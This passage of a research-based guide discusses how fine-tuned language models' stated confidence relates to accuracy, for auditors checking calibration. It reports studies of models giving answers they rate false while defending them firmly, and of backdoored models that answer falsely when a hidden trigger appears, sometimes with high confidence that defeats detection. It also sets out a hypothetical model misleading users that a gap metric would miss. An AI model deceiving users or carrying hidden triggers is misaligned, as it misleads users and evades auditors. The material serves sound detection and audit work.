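Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, studied answers that models themselves rate as false. They asked for two ratings of every answer: belief, which is how likely the answer is to be factually correct, and commitment, which is how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. A sincere speaker's belief and commitment usually agree, but a liar can firmly defend a claim while thinking it false. Each rating used ten named classes with printed ranges, from "Almost certainly incorrect" to "Almost certainly correct" for belief and from "Barely defensible" to "Fully committed defense" for commitment.

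Three open models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, responded to 734 scenarios from three benchmarks. The system prompt told each model whether to answer correctly or incorrectly and how persuasive to sound. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, then read the question, reasoning and answer, but not the two ratings, and flagged deceptive replies. Its flags largely matched those of human annotators.

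When the prompt asked for a false answer in a plain or honest-seeming tone, mean belief in the deceptive replies was between 0.05 and 0.12 for every model and benchmark. Mean commitment was between 0.21 and 0.52. Adding a demand for maximum certainty raised Qwen's commitment on one benchmark from 0.44 to 0.85, and its belief fell from 0.07 to 0.05.

Two of the benchmarks also produced deceptive replies when the prompt didn't ask for falsehood, because the scenarios put the model under pressure or gave it conflicting goals. The main analysis of these replies covers Qwen and GLM. In all eight comparisons, mean commitment was 0.03 to 0.31 higher than mean belief for the deceptive replies and lower than mean belief for the others. Belief in the deceptive answers stayed low in a fresh conversation that contained only the question and the answer, where the two models gave them a mean belief of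 0.16 to 0.56 under the neutral prompt, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the other answers.

The wording of a confidence request can determine whether the auditor gets a rating of belief or of commitment. "How confident are you in this answer?" might elicit either one, whereas the drug-interaction prompt asks for belief, as the percent chance that the answer is right. Commitment still matters to users. In 78% of cases, people who compared two deceptive replies to the same prompt without seeing the ratings said they would be more likely to follow the one with the higher commitment rating.

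But some deliberately installed falsehoods have high belief. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely when an irrelevant trigger appeared in the prompt. They asked the same questions with and without the trigger, and analysed the six combinations of model and trigger in which accuracy was at least 90% without it and at most 60% with it. In two of the six, the false answers had a mean belief of 0.844 and 0.866, and commitment was also high. In one of those two, belief, commitment and token confidence were each at best barely better than chance at separating false answers from true ones.

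A high rating in a fresh context therefore doesn't show whether a model absorbed a mistake by accident or someone trained it to answer falsely. Grading can still expose both, but only if the slice includes the trigger, because grading doesn't depend on the model's opinion. Asad and colleagues also caution that their ratings are reports, not verified beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a fine-tuned model's beliefs are as hard to determine as any other model's, since its apparent beliefs may depend on context or on a role it is playing.

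### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked inside models for a link between stated confidence and the chance of being right. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers, and its weights define a direction in the space of activations.

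One probe was trained to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that didn't mention confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. After ten directions that carried information about accuracy were removed, the confidence probe still explained 96% to 99% of the variance it had explained before.

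Miao and Ungar then pushed the activations along a direction associated with high stated confidence. This moved Llama-3.1-8B's mean stated confidence on the same mathematics problems from 18% at one extreme to 86% at the other. A model's stated confidence can therefore rise without any change in its internal signal of whether it is right. If stated confidence rises by 5 points on a slice, the auditor needs other evidence to conclude that the model has become surer.

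The two researchers conclude that these models have the information but fail to express it. When the researchers steered each stated confidence towards the accuracy probe's estimate, Mistral-7B's ECE on mathematics fell from 0.351 to 0.033.

The two signals can be related even though their directions are nearly perpendicular, because activations along those directions can still rise and fall together. A further test found correlations of up to 0.40 between combinations of the two groups of directions. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash also reached AUROCs above 0.93 on trivia, so their stated confidence must have carried some information about correctness. It is unknown whether the separation exists in models of that size.

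In the same study, the confidence and accuracy directions became opposed when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. The similarity had reached +0.26 when the prompt asked for a rating alone. Miao and Ungar attribute the reversal to reasoning that interferes with self-assessment. But their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result may not apply to an audit that asks for the answer first.

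### Self-knowledge or learned rhetoric

Researchers disagree about whether a model's stated confidence reflects an assessment of its own answer or a way of speaking picked up in training. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) take the second view in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, writing that a language model "has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right". All three are affiliated with a company and argue for a different class of model, and they present no confidence data of their own.

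The best mechanistic evidence for self-assessment comes from Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, they found that information about confidence was already present at the line break after the answer, before the model had to give a rating. When they copied the activations at that line break from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence, the model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. For this model, then, stated confidence drew on information that was present before the rating and went beyond token probabilities.

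In a separate study, Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence also helps predict when models decline to answer, even after they accounted for token confidence. The two signals had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4. Both results support the existence of a self-assessment distinct from token confidence. In the Gemma activations they examined, the researchers found no sign that the model's decisions to decline drew on private knowledge of the right answer beyond these two signals.

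Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced high stated confidence to a small group of components in two models with 3 billion parameters. They took answers that were confidently wrong, replaced them with the right ones and measured which components changed the model's preference for high confidence numbers. Largely the same components were involved on three question sets. These components responded to the model's answer mostly regardless of whether it was correct, which would explain how accuracy can fall on a slice while stated confidence stays the same. Suppressing them cut one model's ECE on factual questions from 0.570 to 0.018.

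Zhao and colleagues searched for the components only in cases where inserting the right answer sharply lowered confidence, so they may have found what drives one kind of error rather than what drives stated confidence in general. The drop in ECE doesn't show that the model got better at recognising its mistakes. Its Brier score afterwards was 0.161, about what a model would get by stating 20% confidence on every answer and being right 20% of the time.

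Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, searched training data for the source of stated confidence. For each answer, they retrieved ten texts that resembled the question and answer and ten that resembled the confidence request and the stated number, then estimated which had more influence on the confidence. In pairwise comparisons for OLMo2-13B, an open model with public training data, the estimates gave the question-and-answer texts more influence 0.78 times for each time they gave them less, as the rhetoric view would predict. For the smaller OLMo2-7B, the ratio was 1.42.

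*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that models do not consistently predict their own success better than an outsider can, though they might be expected to if stated confidence draws on self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which studies behaviour more broadly, gave models a record of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict what they would do. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for an outside model given the same record.

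*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) shows how such comparisons can hide private knowledge. Two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so signs that one will succeed also help predict whether the other will. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, predictors that used a model's own activations did about 5% better on facts and no better on mathematics. Because these predictors rely on activations, they show what a model could report about itself rather than what it does report.

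Models seem to assess their answers, mostly from signs of difficulty that other models can also detect, but a general tendency to give high numbers then distorts the confidence they state. Neither the assessment nor the tendency alone explains all the evidence. Fine-tuning could change either one. If it strengthened only the tendency, stated confidence should rise in both the slice and the control when the answers are held fixed, and AUROC should fall little until the numbers reach the top of the scale.

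### Explaining the worked example

In the worked example, the slice's gap grew because confidence rose by 5 points and accuracy fell by 4.

Confidence rose on the domain slice after fine-tuning but didn't change on the control set. Both sets had the same mix of 60%, 80% and 95% answers before fine-tuning, so confidence had as much room to rise on the control. A general change in style, or in how the model responds to the confidence prompt, should therefore have raised it there too. The cause of the rise seems to be tied to the slice's topic.

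In the published counts, mean confidence on the slice rose more for wrong answers (from 77.1% to 85.2%) than for right ones (from 83.6% to 87.7%). A more assured style on this topic could produce that pattern, since right answers started closer to the maximum and had less room to rise. Learning false content could also produce it, because the newly learned mistakes would add high-confidence errors.

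The 4-point fall in accuracy is eight more errors in 200 questions. If the grades in the two runs have a correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval for the fall runs from about −1 to 9 points, so the fall could be due to chance. If it is real, the most likely explanations are lost knowledge and false content. It is less likely that the model gave answers it rates as false, because the number of errors it stated with 95% confidence rose from 12 to 30 when the prompt asked for the chance of being right.

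False content would explain both parts, so the auditor should test for it first:

1. Ask both versions each slice question ten times. Including the original model shows which answers were already unstable.
2. If the fine-tuned model keeps choosing the same new wrong option with high token confidence, search the training data for that claim. If its errors vary and token confidence has fallen, lost knowledge is more likely.
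3. Have both versions rate the original model's answers with three wordings. If the fine-tuned model gives higher ratings with only one wording, the cause is probably its response to the prompt. If it does so with all three, it has probably become more assured on this topic.

### Why an unchanged gap does not clear a model

The gap can stay almost the same when accuracy and confidence fall together. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on the slice and states 80% confidence in every answer. After fine-tuning, it misleads users with false answers to a fifth of the questions and states 5% confidence in those answers, similar to the belief ratings for false answers in the study by Asad and colleagues. Accuracy falls to 64% and mean confidence to 65%. The gap is only 1 point, so the auditor would see the problem only in the separate figures for accuracy and confidence.

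Errors at different confidence levels can also cancel, as they did in the small model, which had a gap of 0.4 points and an ECE of 0.18. The auditor should therefore check ECE and AUROC for changes before concluding that fine-tuning did no harm.

A small audit may also be too imprecise to rule out a shift. With the worked example's standard error of 2.8 points, a difference-in-differences of zero would have an interval from about −5.5 to 5.5 points. To show that any change is smaller than 3 points, the auditor should register that margin in advance and require the whole interval to lie between −3 and 3 points. That would take about 670 slice questions and 1,340 control questions, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

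The slice may also contain too few questions affected by a fault to shift the gap noticeably. A fault that raises the gap by 40 points on 5% of the slice adds only 2 points to the slice's overall gap. If a fault affects 1% of a domain, there is a 13% chance that a random sample of 200 questions will include no affected questions. If the fault needs a trigger that the auditor doesn't know about, adding more ordinary questions won't reveal it.
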